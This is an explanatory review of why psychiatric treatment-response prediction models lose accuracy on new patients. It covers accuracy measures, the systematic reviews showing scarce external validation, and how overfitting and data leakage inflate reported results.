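# Why treatment-response models in psychiatry fail on new patients, and what AI treatment recommenders should prove before use

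## What a treatment-response model predicts and how its accuracy is measured

A treatment-response model uses data about a patient to predict how that patient will do on a treatment. Psychiatric researchers have built such models for antidepressants, antipsychotics, psychotherapy and magnetic brain stimulation, with inputs ranging from a short questionnaire to a brain scan. They hope to reduce guesswork in prescribing. An AI recommender also proposes a treatment, either to the clinician or directly to the patient. Its proposals are worth following only if predictions of this kind are accurate.

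*Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* reports a 30 to 40% chance that symptoms will almost disappear within 12 weeks of starting a first antidepressant. The systematic review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) puts the chance of substantial improvement at 42 to 53%. It describes the usual way of choosing an antidepressant as trial and error. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a guideline on depression, emphasises choosing together with the patient, based on the patient's values, preferences and past treatment. These are sensible grounds, but they give the clinician little basis for predicting which of several reasonable drugs will work. In schizophrenia, the chance of improvement depends heavily on the stage of illness. Correll (2025), in *Long-acting injectable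 antipsychotics for patients with first-episode and early-phase schizophrenia*, reports that 52% of patients in a first episode were much improved, compared with 30% of those who had had several episodes.

A patient given the wrong drug can stay ill for weeks before the treatment changes. Older depression guidelines allowed up to eight weeks before any change of plan, according to *Urgency to treat and early optimized treatment in major depressive disorder*, which favours reassessing after one to four weeks. For antipsychotics, *Schizophrenia treatment preferences of psychiatrists versus guidelines* cites American guidance that requires two failed six-week trials before a clinician calls the illness treatment-resistant; the median psychiatrist in that study would switch after four weeks. Failed depression treatments raise the risk of suicide and lead patients to leave care, and Correll links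 relapse in schizophrenia to more suicide attempts and poorer response later on. Patients may also have side effects from a drug that never helped them. These side effects differ by drug. Musil (2026), in *From pills to pounds*, lists mirtazapine among the antidepressants that cause the most weight gain and bupropion among those that cause little or none.

### What goes in and what comes out

Most inputs are things a clinic could collect anyway, such as age, sex, symptom ratings, other illnesses and earlier treatments. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) used 125 variables that five antipsychotic trials had all recorded before treatment, including vital signs, blood counts, blood chemistry and urine tests. Other teams add genetic markers, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Some also include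 the patient's change in symptoms over the first weeks of treatment. That tends to make prediction easier, but a model that needs week-two scores cannot help choose the first drug.

What comes out is either a forecast symptom score or, more often, a probability that the patient will respond. "Respond" depends on a rating scale, and five scales recur throughout this literature:

- The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) measures schizophrenia symptoms, which a clinician rates after an interview.
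- The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D) and the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) are clinicians' ratings of depression.
- The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) has nine questions about depression that patients answer themselves.
- The Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology (QIDS) comes in a clinician's version and a self-report version.

Response means that the symptom score falls by a set amount, usually at least 50% in depression. Remission means that the score ends below a set level, regardless of where it started. On the HAM-D, that is commonly a score of 7 or less. *Predictive modeling of response to repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in treatment-resistant depression* uses a PHQ-9 score below 5. A severely ill patient can therefore respond without remitting, and a mildly ill patient can remit after a modest improvement.

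Schizophrenia researchers agree less about the cut-off. According to Correll, a 20% fall in the PANSS score corresponds to a clinician's rating of "minimally improved", and a fall of about 50% to "much improved". Chekroud used a cut-off of 25% after four weeks. Studies also calculate the percentage differently. *The Use of the Health of the Nation Outcome Scales* subtracts 30 points first, because 30 is the lowest possible PANSS total. A patient who goes from 90 to 60 has improved by a third on the raw score and by half on the corrected one, so may count as a responder in one study but not in another. Remission in schizophrenia requires a rating of mild or better on each of eight core PANSS items. The original definition also requires this to last six months, but many studies drop that condition.

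Two models of "response" may therefore predict different events, so a difference in their accuracy does not necessarily mean that one is better.

### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients start the same drug and 400 of them respond. Pairing every responder with every non-responder gives 240,000 pairs. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the responder the higher probability. A model with an AUC of 0.65 ranks 156,000 pairs correctly. Guessing would rank about 120,000 correctly, an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. There is no universal threshold for a good AUC. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that 0.8 might count as high in a field with strong predictors and 0.6 in a field without them.

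To guide a decision about a single patient, a model's probability has to be turned into a yes or a no. Once researchers choose a threshold for doing this, sensitivity is the share of responders the model correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of non-responders it correctly identifies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, with 50% equal to guessing. Plain accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is more common. If 600 of 1,000 patients don't respond, a model that predicts failure for everyone has a plain accuracy of 60% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

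If the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, it correctly identifies 240 of the 400 responders and wrongly predicts response for 240 of the 600 non-responders. Half of the 480 patients predicted to respond therefore do so. The table compares this model with a weaker one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.54.

| | Both at 0.60 | Both at 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to respond | 480 | 492 |
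| Of these, number who respond | 240 (50%) | 216 (44%) |
| Predicted not to respond | 520 | 508 |
| Of these, number who respond | 160 (31%) | 184 (36%) |

Before the prediction, every patient had a 40% chance of responding. A positive prediction from the better model raises that chance to 50%, and one from the weaker model raises it to only about 44%. The positive predictive value is this updated chance. In a large enough sample, the difference between the weaker model's 54% accuracy and chance would be highly statistically significant, but it probably wouldn't change what any clinician prescribes.

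Whether even the better model is useful depends on the lowest chance of success at which the clinician would treat. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends a measure that takes this threshold, *t*, into account. The measure, net benefit, is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives multiplied by *t*/(1 − *t*). If a clinician would try the drug on anyone with at least a 30% chance, following the better model gives a net benefit of 0.24 − 0.24 × 0.43, or about 0.137. Treating everybody gives 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.43, or about 0.143, so this clinician would do better without the model. As the table shows, even patients with a negative prediction have a 31% chance, which is above the threshold. At a threshold of 40%, following the model is better, with a net benefit of 0.08 compared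 with zero for treating everybody.

Van Calster and colleagues advise against using balanced accuracy at all. It treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious, and at most of the thresholds that make clinical sense, a model with incorrect probabilities can score higher than one with correct probabilities. Readers still need to know what it is because psychiatric papers often report it.

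Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 50% chance of responding, about half respond. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the rank order of the predictions. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a patient with a 50% chance of responding would then get a prediction of 0.5%. Researchers check calibration by plotting predicted against observed rates, and they often add the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. Calibration matters a great deal for a recommender that compares drugs. If it prefers a drug with a predicted 55% chance of response to one with 48%, an error of ten percentage points in either figure can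 reverse the advice.

### Why an accurate model may not help choose a drug

The example so far involves one drug, which we can call drug A. The better model has sorted the patients into 480 who respond to drug A at a rate of 50% and 520 who respond at 31%. Suppose the clinician could prescribe drug B instead and has to decide which drug each group should take.

The table doesn't show how these patients would respond to drug B. They might respond to B at the same rates as to A, 50% for the 480 patients and 31% for the other 520. In that case, the model has identified people who tend to get better, and the choice between A and B makes no difference to either group. But B might instead work for 40% of patients in both groups. Giving A to the 480 and B to the 520 would then produce about 448 responders, compared with 400 if everyone took the same drug. The model predicts response to A equally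 accurately in both cases, but using it to choose a drug adds about 48 responders in the second case and none in the first.

A prognostic marker predicts a patient's outcome whatever the treatment, while a predictive marker predicts which of two treatments will work better for that patient. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* explains that data on patients who all received one therapy generally cannot show which kind a marker is, so researchers need a comparison group, preferably a randomised one. Even a true predictive marker may not help in choosing a treatment. If drug B beat drug A by ten points in patients with the marker and by four in those without it, everyone should take B unless its side effects or cost outweighed the gain. The most useful markers identify groups of patients who do better on different drugs, and psychiatric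 researchers have had great difficulty finding them.

*Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) uses "predictive model" for any model of likely response to a treatment, so a model can be predictive in that sense without containing any predictive markers.

### Testing on familiar patients and on new ones

All these measures depend on which patients researchers use to compute them. A model nearly always looks good on its development data, the records researchers used to build and tune it. This is partly because of overfitting, which means the model has picked up chance features of those patients that will not recur in others. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that an overfitted model typically performs poorly in new data, with a calibration slope below 1.

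Internal validation is meant to correct for this by testing the model on held-out patients from the same dataset. In cross-validation, the most common form, researchers divide the patients into, say, ten parts, build a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test once. They average the ten results. The procedure works only if they redo every model-building step each time, including the selection of variables. If they first pick the 20 most promising variables using all the patients, information about the test patients has already reached the model. This error, called data leakage, makes the model look more accurate than it is.

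External validation tests the finished model on patients from a different trial, place or period. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, distinguish tests on later patients, on patients in another location, and on patients in another kind of care, such as general practice instead of a specialist clinic. The researchers must apply the model unchanged, because refitting it to the new patients would make it a different model. A random split of one dataset does not count, however large the dataset, because both halves share the same clinics, raters and entry rules. Only new data can show how the model performs under distribution shift, when the patients, measurements or outcomes differ from those it was built on. Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "validated model" because performance varies from place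 to place, and because a study can be called a "validation" even when the model did badly in it.

External validation does not show whether patients do better when clinicians use the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients through a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, clinicians might withhold a drug from people with a low predicted chance of recovery. If those people then do badly, the prediction looks correct, and nobody finds out that the drug would have helped. An impact trial directly tests whether using the model helps patients by randomly assigning them to care with or without it.

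### Why psychiatry is a good test case

Treatment response is hard to predict in psychiatry. No blood test shows whether a depression has lifted, so the outcome is a person's rating, and ratings are noisy. *Are informants required to obtain valid ratings* found that the PANSS detects less change when raters rely only on the patient interview and have no information from people who know the patient. Outcomes also depend on how researchers analyse the data. STAR*D, a US trial with 4,041 outpatients, is the largest treatment study of depression in ordinary care, and *Restoring STAR*D* found markedly lower remission rates after reanalysing it under its original protocol. A model trained on such outcomes learns some of the noise in them.

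Samples are also small relative to the number of variables researchers consider. The five trials that Chekroud used had 1,511 patients in total, or about 300 per trial, for 125 candidate variables. A brain scan can supply thousands of variables.

Psychiatry has a stock of finished trials whose patient-level data outsiders can obtain, which many fields lack. The STAR*D records, for example, are in a public archive run by the US National Institute of Mental Health. Reusing them takes some work. *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* used the archived version and found that variable names and formats differed from those in an earlier team's copy. Still, researchers can build a model on one trial and run it, unchanged, on patients whom another team recruited, treated and rated years before.

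## Reviews of published models: how they were built and how few were tested on new patients

Most teams have never run their finished model on another team's patients, though this costs little compared with recruiting new ones. The evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers search the literature under fixed rules and record how each study built and tested its model. Salazar de Pablo, Studerus and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, searched up to July 2019 and found 584 studies that had developed a prediction model for a mental disorder. Of these, 61 included a proper internal validation and 27 an external one. Meehan and colleagues searched up to September 2020 and counted models instead of studies. They found 308, of which 62 (20%) had been tested on an independent sample.

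The gap between 27 in 584 (5%) and 20% probably arose more because the reviews counted different sets of studies than because the field progressed in 14 months. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues counted every modelling study they could find. If they had counted only the 89 that met their own entry rules, their figure would have been 30%. Meehan and colleagues included only models with a reported accuracy for individual patients, and excluded those that relied mostly on brain scans or genes.

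Few of these models had anything to do with choosing a treatment. Only 27 of Meehan's 308 predicted treatment response, and the rest diagnosed an illness or forecast its onset or course. The older figures therefore describe psychiatric prediction in general. Several newer reviews look at treatment specifically, each in a narrower area:

- *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* covers studies that modelled at least two antidepressant treatments.
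- Ntam, Huebner and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning approaches in the therapeutic outcome prediction in major depressive disorder*, work at Germany's drug regulator and reviewed models for drugs, psychotherapy and magnetic stimulation.
- *Optimizing Treatment Strategies in the Bipolar Disorder Spectrum With Classical AI Approaches* (2026) covers response, relapse, dosing and side effects in bipolar disorder.
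- Tait, Kellett and Delgadillo (2025), in *Using machine learning methods to predict the outcome of psychological therapies*, reviewed models for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

| Review | Literature searched up to | Number found | Externally validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salazar de Pablo and colleagues | July 2019 | 584 studies | 27 (5%) |
| Meehan and colleagues | September 2020 | 308 models | 62 (20%) |
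| Ntam and colleagues | December 2024 | 29 studies | 6 (21%) |
| *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection* | 2025 | 19 studies | 7 (37%) |
| *Optimizing Treatment Strategies in the Bipolar Disorder Spectrum* | November 2025 | 35 studies | 2 (6%) |
| Tait and colleagues | Published 2025 | 17 studies | 1 (6%) |

Even these counts slightly overstate how much external testing was done. The two bipolar studies used Nordic registries of about 45,000 patients each to predict relapse or death, so none of the 35 had tested a model of response to a particular drug on an independent cohort. In the antidepressant review, one of the seven teams had externally validated its model for only one of its drugs.

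The rows also can't be added together, because some of the studies built different models from the same patients' data. Seven of the 29 studies that Ntam and colleagues reviewed used data from EMBARC, a single trial of sertraline against placebo, and so did three of the 19 in the antidepressant review.

### How researchers built the models

Meehan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how researchers develop these models. One of their main measures is the number of outcome events per candidate predictor. If 160 patients in a dataset remit and the researchers consider 40 variables, they have four events per predictor. A common rule of thumb is at least ten, and statisticians have more recently recommended at least 20. Among the 238 models for which Meehan and colleagues could estimate the figure, the median was about four. Only 27% reached ten and 17% reached 20. So few events make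 overfitting likely. None of the 228 studies reported its number of events per predictor.

The choice of predictors made this worse. Only 19 of 220 development studies fixed their candidate variables in advance from earlier research or clinical knowledge. Most used their own data to select variables, and about a quarter kept those significantly associated with the outcome when tested one at a time. For a fifth of the models, researchers also tried several algorithms and kept the one that scored best.

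Internal validation should catch much of the resulting optimism. Three-quarters of the 308 models had some form of it, but Meehan and colleagues judged it adequate for only 35. Researchers had repeated every selection and tuning step inside the cross-validation, or fixed the predictors beforehand, for only 25 of the 110 cross-validated models. The other 85 were open to data leakage. Researchers had checked calibration for 68 of the 308 models.

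Many papers also leave out what an outsider would need to run the model, so only its developers can test it on new patients. Among the validated studies that Salazar de Pablo and colleagues examined, about 10% presented the model in full and 47% gave no details of it. The tables in the newer reviews show that only two of the 29 depression studies and seven of the 35 bipolar studies made their code available.

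### The highest scores come from small samples

AUCs in the antidepressant review range from 0.59 to 0.95. The studies near the top tend to be small, use brain or genetic data, and rely on internal validation alone. One team applied deep learning to the EEGs of 224 patients and reported accuracies between 87% and 95%, with no external test. The largest study in the review used the health records of 77,226 patients and tested its model at other sites, and its AUC was between 0.63 and 0.66.

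The review cannot show whether EEG works better than health records, because the models that used different types of data also differed in sample size and kind of validation. The scores of the models that used EEG or imaging might reflect a real signal or overfitting.

In bipolar disorder, too, smaller studies reported better results. A study of 43 patients, which used laboratory-grown cells to predict response to mood stabilisers, reported an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. Another model had only six patients with bipolar disorder and reached 99% on its best measure. A study of long-term treatment in 31,518 patients reported an accuracy of 50 to 62%. Biology probably doesn't explain all of this difference.

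Reviews of EEG and imaging give similar grounds for caution. Maggioni (2025), in *Can Machine Learning predict therapeutic outcomes in affective and not affective psychosis?*, reports a pooled accuracy of 88% for EEG models, the highest of any input, but rates 44 of the studies at high risk of bias. *Neuroimaging Insights into the Public Health Burden of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* notes small samples and limited validation in EEG research, and recommends combining EEG with clinical variables. In depression, *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* includes seven studies of treatment outcome, most based on brain imaging. Two of these, with 188 and 229 patients, reached accuracies of 66% and 68% in internal validation but had no external test, and a third had 21 patients.

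*Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Treatment Response in Patients With Anxiety Disorders* (2026) reviewed models for cognitive behavioural therapy, with a search up to August 2025. It found 11 studies and pooled nine, with an average accuracy of 74%. Reported accuracy fell over the decade, from about 90% for the best model in 2015 to about 50% for the weakest in 2024. The pooled studies from 2014 and 2015 had between 23 and 49 patients each, whereas later ones included samples of 410 and 13,857. The decline is more likely due to inflated early figures than to worse algorithms. The reviewers note that small studies often overestimate accuracy.

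The same review favours models that combine several types of data, citing an accuracy of 82%. That figure comes from a single dataset and has a confidence interval of 66% to 92%, so it is weak support for collecting more expensive data.

### What happens to accuracy on new patients

The cleanest way to measure the loss is to compare each model's AUC in the development data with its AUC in an independent sample. Meehan and colleagues could do this for 49 models, and 38 did worse in the independent sample. If moving to new patients made no difference, about half would have done worse by chance. The other 11 did as well or better, but only four of those had validation data with more than 100 patients who experienced the outcome, the number usually recommended.

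Some of this loss is unsurprising, since the development figures for some models were not corrected for overfitting. The comparison therefore overstates how much of the loss a careful internal validation would have missed. It still shows how far performance fell short of what a reader would have expected from the published development figures.

Salazar de Pablo and colleagues were more optimistic. Across 18 studies, they found a correlation of 0.78 between accuracy in the development data and accuracy outside it, and suggested that journal editors could use this to judge unvalidated models. That seems a mistake, because a correlation shows whether the models keep roughly the same order but doesn't measure how much accuracy they all lose. If every model's AUC fell by 0.15, the correlation would be 1. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.95.

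They also found no significant difference in accuracy between internally and externally validated models, and took this as evidence that good internal validation is a reliable guide. But Meehan's comparison deserves more weight because it is of the same model in different samples, while theirs is of different models that predict different things.

The size of the loss varies widely. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* describes four studies with external validation, and all four models did worse on new patients. One lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. Another fell from a balanced accuracy of 78.9% to 59.3%, which would take it from apparently useful to little better than guessing. In the antidepressant review, the team that externally validated one of its models saw performance fall from an internal average of 70.1% to 61.3%.

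Burghoorn and colleagues looked only at how models of treatment outcome performed in external validation. Their November 2021 search found 28 studies in mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. They could pool 28 models from 21 of these studies, and the average discrimination was 0.72.

That average is a poor guide to how any particular model will perform. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of another comparable study would fall, runs from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.89, which is excellent. If the results follow the bell curve that the calculation assumes, roughly one new result in six would fall below 0.6 and one in five above 0.8.

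A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which describes how precisely researchers know the average. Burghoorn and colleagues mislabel their prediction interval as a confidence interval at one point. In a second analysis, restricted to studies that reported an AUC or its equivalent, the average was 0.76, with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.80 and a prediction interval of 0.51 to 0.90. Researchers therefore know the average fairly well, but a clinic considering one more model still has very little idea how well it would perform.

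Even the average is probably too high, because when a study tested several models for the same outcome, Burghoorn and colleagues used the one with the best result. For example, if five models all have a true AUC of 0.65 and chance independently moves each result up or down by about 0.04, the best of the five will score about 0.70 on average. Models tested on the same patients share some of their errors, so the real bias would usually be smaller, but always upward. Burghoorn and colleagues chose this rule to match an earlier review, and no standard guidance existed on which model to pick.

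There are two more reasons not to read 0.72 as the accuracy of treatment-response models. First, the pooled outcomes include employment and criminal offending as well as symptoms, and the two studies of these social outcomes were among the best performers. Second, the 18 models for depression did significantly worse than the ten for other disorders. But these reviews haven't found what makes some models work and others fail. The type of disorder explained only about 3% of the variation between results, and neither the number nor the type of predictors explained a significant amount.

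### What a "high risk of bias" rating means

Most reviews grade studies with PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool. *Risk prediction models for depression in patients with coronary heart disease* describes its 20 questions in four domains, which cover the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the study had enough patients and whether it handled missing data appropriately. One answer of "no" or "probably no" puts the domain at high risk of bias, and one high-risk domain puts the whole study at high risk, even if it does well on the other 19 questions.

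Under this rule, Meehan and colleagues rated 94.5% of model developments at high risk, and Salazar de Pablo and colleagues gave 94.3% of the studies they reviewed the same rating. Meehan and colleagues concede that the rule may make the models look worse than they are. Some of the questions also assume traditional regression and may be unfair to newer methods with built-in protection against overfitting, although Meehan and colleagues note that evidence for such protection is scarce.

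A rating of high risk of bias means that flaws in the study could have distorted the model's reported accuracy, usually upwards, so readers can't rely on that figure. The model might still work, but finding out requires a proper test on new patients. These tests can be flawed too, and Meehan and colleagues rated 69% of external validations at high risk.

Newer reviews often use an updated version, PROBAST+AI, and their ratings vary widely. Tait and colleagues rated all 17 PTSD studies at high risk. The anxiety review gave that rating to six of 11 studies. The antidepressant review gave it to only four of 19 at the development stage and rated ten at low risk. At least some of the difference probably comes from how strictly the reviewers rated the studies, rather than from better research. The antidepressant reviewers reported that calibration was almost entirely absent from their 19 studies,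 and Meehan and colleagues counted missing calibration among the causes of high risk.

When a review reports that most studies are at high risk and that most lack external validation, the missing validation may already be part of the reason for the high-risk ratings. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* used a version of the tool in which the lack of an external test is enough on its own for a high-risk rating, so its reviewers also reported ratings without that question. The bipolar review likewise gives missing external validation as a reason for its high-risk ratings.

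Burghoorn and colleagues also used PROBAST to assess whether each model suited ordinary care. They had serious concerns about 12 studies because of strict entry rules, and about seven because a clinic would struggle to collect the predictors. One model needed a brain scan to measure the connectivity of the amygdala. Only two of the 28 studies raised little concern about either bias or suitability. Both studied patients similar to those in everyday practice and used plain logistic regression with predictors that were easy to obtain.

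### Missing failures and signs of improvement

Reviewers can only count what researchers publish. A team whose model fails on new patients may drop it and build another. Meehan and colleagues describe this as common and say it leaves many competing models for the same outcome. Nobody knows how many failed tests have gone unreported. If failed tests are less likely to be published, the published external results, including the 0.72 average, are too favourable.

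Statistical checks for missing studies offer limited reassurance, because with so few studies and such different outcomes they could easily miss a real problem. These checks test whether small studies tend to report different results from large ones. The bipolar review found no significant sign of this in its formal test, even though it singled out three small studies with suspiciously high scores. The anxiety review found a sign of it for specificity but not for sensitivity or accuracy.

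The field may well be improving. Meehan and colleagues judged that methods had become more robust over time, and about 70% of the studies they reviewed had appeared in the previous five years. Some well-tested models were about as accurate as established risk scores for heart disease and cancer. The falling accuracy in anxiety research is also a sign of improvement if larger samples are replacing inflated results with realistic ones. Ntam and colleagues counted five of their six external validations as successful.

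The strongest progress, however, has been in models that do not guide treatment choice. In the review by Salazar de Pablo and colleagues, all the models that had been replicated twice predicted the onset of an illness, such as psychosis or depression. Meehan and colleagues found studies of use in practice for only one model, and it too predicted psychosis. The table does not clearly show that external validation is becoming routine for treatment models, since the share validated this way ranges from 6% to 37% in reviews published within about a year of each other.

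Some recent studies meet a higher standard. One of the Nordic bipolar studies reported calibration slopes between 0.82 and 0.95, so its predictions were only somewhat too extreme. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2026) reports models that carried over to different groups of patients with psychosis, with promising calibration and net benefit. It also reports that performance differed by sex, ethnicity and medication, which few of the older studies would have been large enough to check.

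## Statistical theory and simulation: how small samples and model tuning inflate accuracy

In the reviews, the highest scores came from the smallest samples. Statistical theory predicts this pattern even if every researcher is honest and none of the models has any skill. A model built on few patients easily fits chance features of those patients, and even a correctly built model can score well by luck when it is tested on few patients.

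### How overfitting happens

Suppose researchers have 1,000 measurements from each of 100 patients, 50 of whom responded to a drug, and none of the measurements is related to response. Responders and non-responders will still differ a little on nearly all of them, because two groups of 50 people rarely have exactly the same average. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 measurements will differ significantly by chance, each by roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

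If the researchers keep those 50 and sum them, scoring each so that responders average higher, the total will correctly classify about 95% of the 100 patients, because the modest chance differences add up. In new patients those differences disappear, and the total is right half the time.

Regression can produce the same result less visibly. It gives each predictor a coefficient, or weight, set to best fit the outcomes in the development data. Each coefficient therefore reflects both the predictor's true relationship with the outcome and chance patterns in that sample. The chance part is small with ten predictors and thousands of patients, but it can easily be larger than the true part with hundreds of predictors and 40 responders.

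Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) explain in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that overfitting depends on all the candidate predictors, including those the researchers tried and dropped. In the example, the final model has 50 variables, but the overfitting came from searching through 1,000.

Researchers still make the mistake of counting only the predictors that remain after selection. A lung cancer study, *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, had 136 recurrences and 23 candidate predictors, or 5.9 events per predictor. Its researchers used the data to cut the predictors to five, recalculated the figure as 27.2, and concluded that their sample was large enough. They even cited Riley's work in support.

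### What the elastic net does

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards zero so that the predictions become less extreme. Meehan and colleagues found it in 59 of the 157 regression-based models in their review. The elastic net is a common version. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients (β) that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. The elastic net adds a penalty for large coefficients and minimises

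−(log-likelihood)/*n* + λ [α Σ|β| + ½(1 − α) Σβ²]

where *n* is the number of patients and the sums run over all the predictors, usually after rescaling them to a common spread.

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary regression, and as λ rises the coefficients shrink. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls the kind of penalty. When α is 1, the method is called the lasso and sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the model. When α is 0, it is called ridge regression and keeps every predictor but shrinks its coefficient. Values in between combine the two penalties.

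In a linear model of a standardised symptom score with uncorrelated predictors, for example, setting λ to 0.2 and α to 0.5 shrinks a coefficient of 0.50 to 0.36 and a coefficient of 0.08 to zero. The smaller coefficient was more likely to be noise, so predictions for new patients will usually improve.

But researchers have to estimate the right λ from the same small dataset, and Riley and colleagues warn that this estimate is often too imprecise to correct the overfitting. When a model looks excellent by chance, the estimated λ also tends to be too small, so shrinkage is least reliable when researchers most need it. The lasso or elastic net might also keep different predictors in another sample of the same size, so the list of predictors it keeps is weak evidence about biology.

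### Choosing settings without spoiling the test

Researchers usually choose λ and α by cross-validation. If they try ten values of α and 100 of λ, they compare 1,000 versions of the model and keep the one with the best score. This is a sensible way to choose a version, but the best score is too high as an estimate of accuracy, because that version probably did well on these particular patients partly by chance.

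Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the test by running one cross-validation inside another. With 100 patients, it works like this:

1. Set aside ten patients.
2. Use only the other 90 to choose the variables and settings, with a complete cross-validation among those 90.
3. Build a model on the 90 with these choices and use it to predict the outcomes of the ten.
4. Repeat with a different ten until every patient has been set aside once, then average the results.

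Each round may choose different variables and settings, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works. To build the model that will be used, the researchers run the procedure once more on all 100 patients.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested how much the nesting matters. They generated random values of 50 variables for imaginary participants, split the participants evenly into two groups, and tried to predict each participant's group from the variables. Because the values were random, the correct accuracy was 50%. They repeated this 50 times at each sample size, from 20 to 1,000, with both a simple and a more complex algorithm.

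Selecting variables and tuning settings on all the data before cross-validating produced accuracy well above 50%. The excess was largest in small samples but was still present at a sample size of 1,000. Nested cross-validation gave about 50% at every sample size, as did setting part of the data aside at the start and using it only once.

They also tried nesting only one of the two steps. When they nested only the tuning and selected variables on all the data, accuracy was significantly too high at every sample size, but it was close to 50% when they nested only the selection and tuned on all the data. Selection inflated accuracy more here partly because it cut 50 variables to a much smaller number. Tuning could matter more for a model that keeps all its variables but has many settings.

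Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, tested the method of an earlier treatment-response study. That study's team had extracted 6,424 EEG features from patients taking the antidepressant escitalopram, and had used every patient to select the best features before cross-validating. When Shim and colleagues applied the same steps to simulated data with the same number of features, average accuracy was 80 to 82%. It fell to 59 to 62% when they selected features inside the cross-validation. With the loosest selection rule, accuracy was 83% using the original method and 50% using the corrected one, so the apparent accuracy was entirely spurious.

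Shim and colleagues then used real EEGs from 58 patients with PTSD and 58 healthy people. Selecting features outside the cross-validation loop gave 77 to 80% accuracy, and selecting them inside gave 68%. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the published accuracy in the escitalopram study was real. As they point out, this does not prove that the escitalopram result was wrong.

### Other kinds of data leakage

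Selecting variables on all the data is one form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the term for any spurious relationship between predictors and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They list eight types in three groups.

One group of errors comes from failing to keep training and test data apart. Besides variable selection, this includes having no test data, leaving duplicate records in the dataset, and filling in missing values using everybody's data. Another group comes from using predictors that would not be available when the prediction is made, or that would give the answer away. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs. A depression model would have the same flaw if it used a later switch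 of antidepressant to predict whether the original drug had worked.

In the remaining group, the test data do not match the claim. Some studies put different records from the same patient in both the training and test data, then claim that the model works on new patients. Others leave out difficult cases, as one autism study did when it excluded people with borderline autism.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One entry is a review of 100 neuropsychiatry papers, 53 of which had no separate test data or processed the training and test data together. The totals come from reviews conducted to find errors, so they do not show how common leakage is in science generally.

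Leakage can also make complicated methods look better than simple ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed four political science papers in which machine learning seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. They found leakage in all four, and once they corrected it, the complex models were not meaningfully better.

The size of the inflation varies widely. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced five kinds of leakage into models that used brain scans from four large datasets. In one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people, a correct analysis could not predict attention problems, with a correlation of 0.01 between predicted and actual scores. Selecting features on all the data raised the correlation to 0.48. For age, which brain scans predict well,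 the same error raised it only from 0.80 to 0.83.

Other errors mattered less. Correcting for differences between scanning sites using all the data, instead of only the training data, had almost no effect. Adjusting for covariates such as sex in the same way lowered the scores. Leaky feature selection had the least effect in the largest dataset, which included nearly 8,000 children. In subsamples of 100 people, the effects of leakage were much less predictable.

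The contrast between age and attention problems is worrying for treatment-response models, because leakage can account for most of the apparent accuracy when the true signal is weak, and the signal for treatment response is probably weak. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a prominent 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. When a later team removed the leaky feature selection, no predictive power remained. The journal has retracted the paper, which other researchers had by then cited 254 times.

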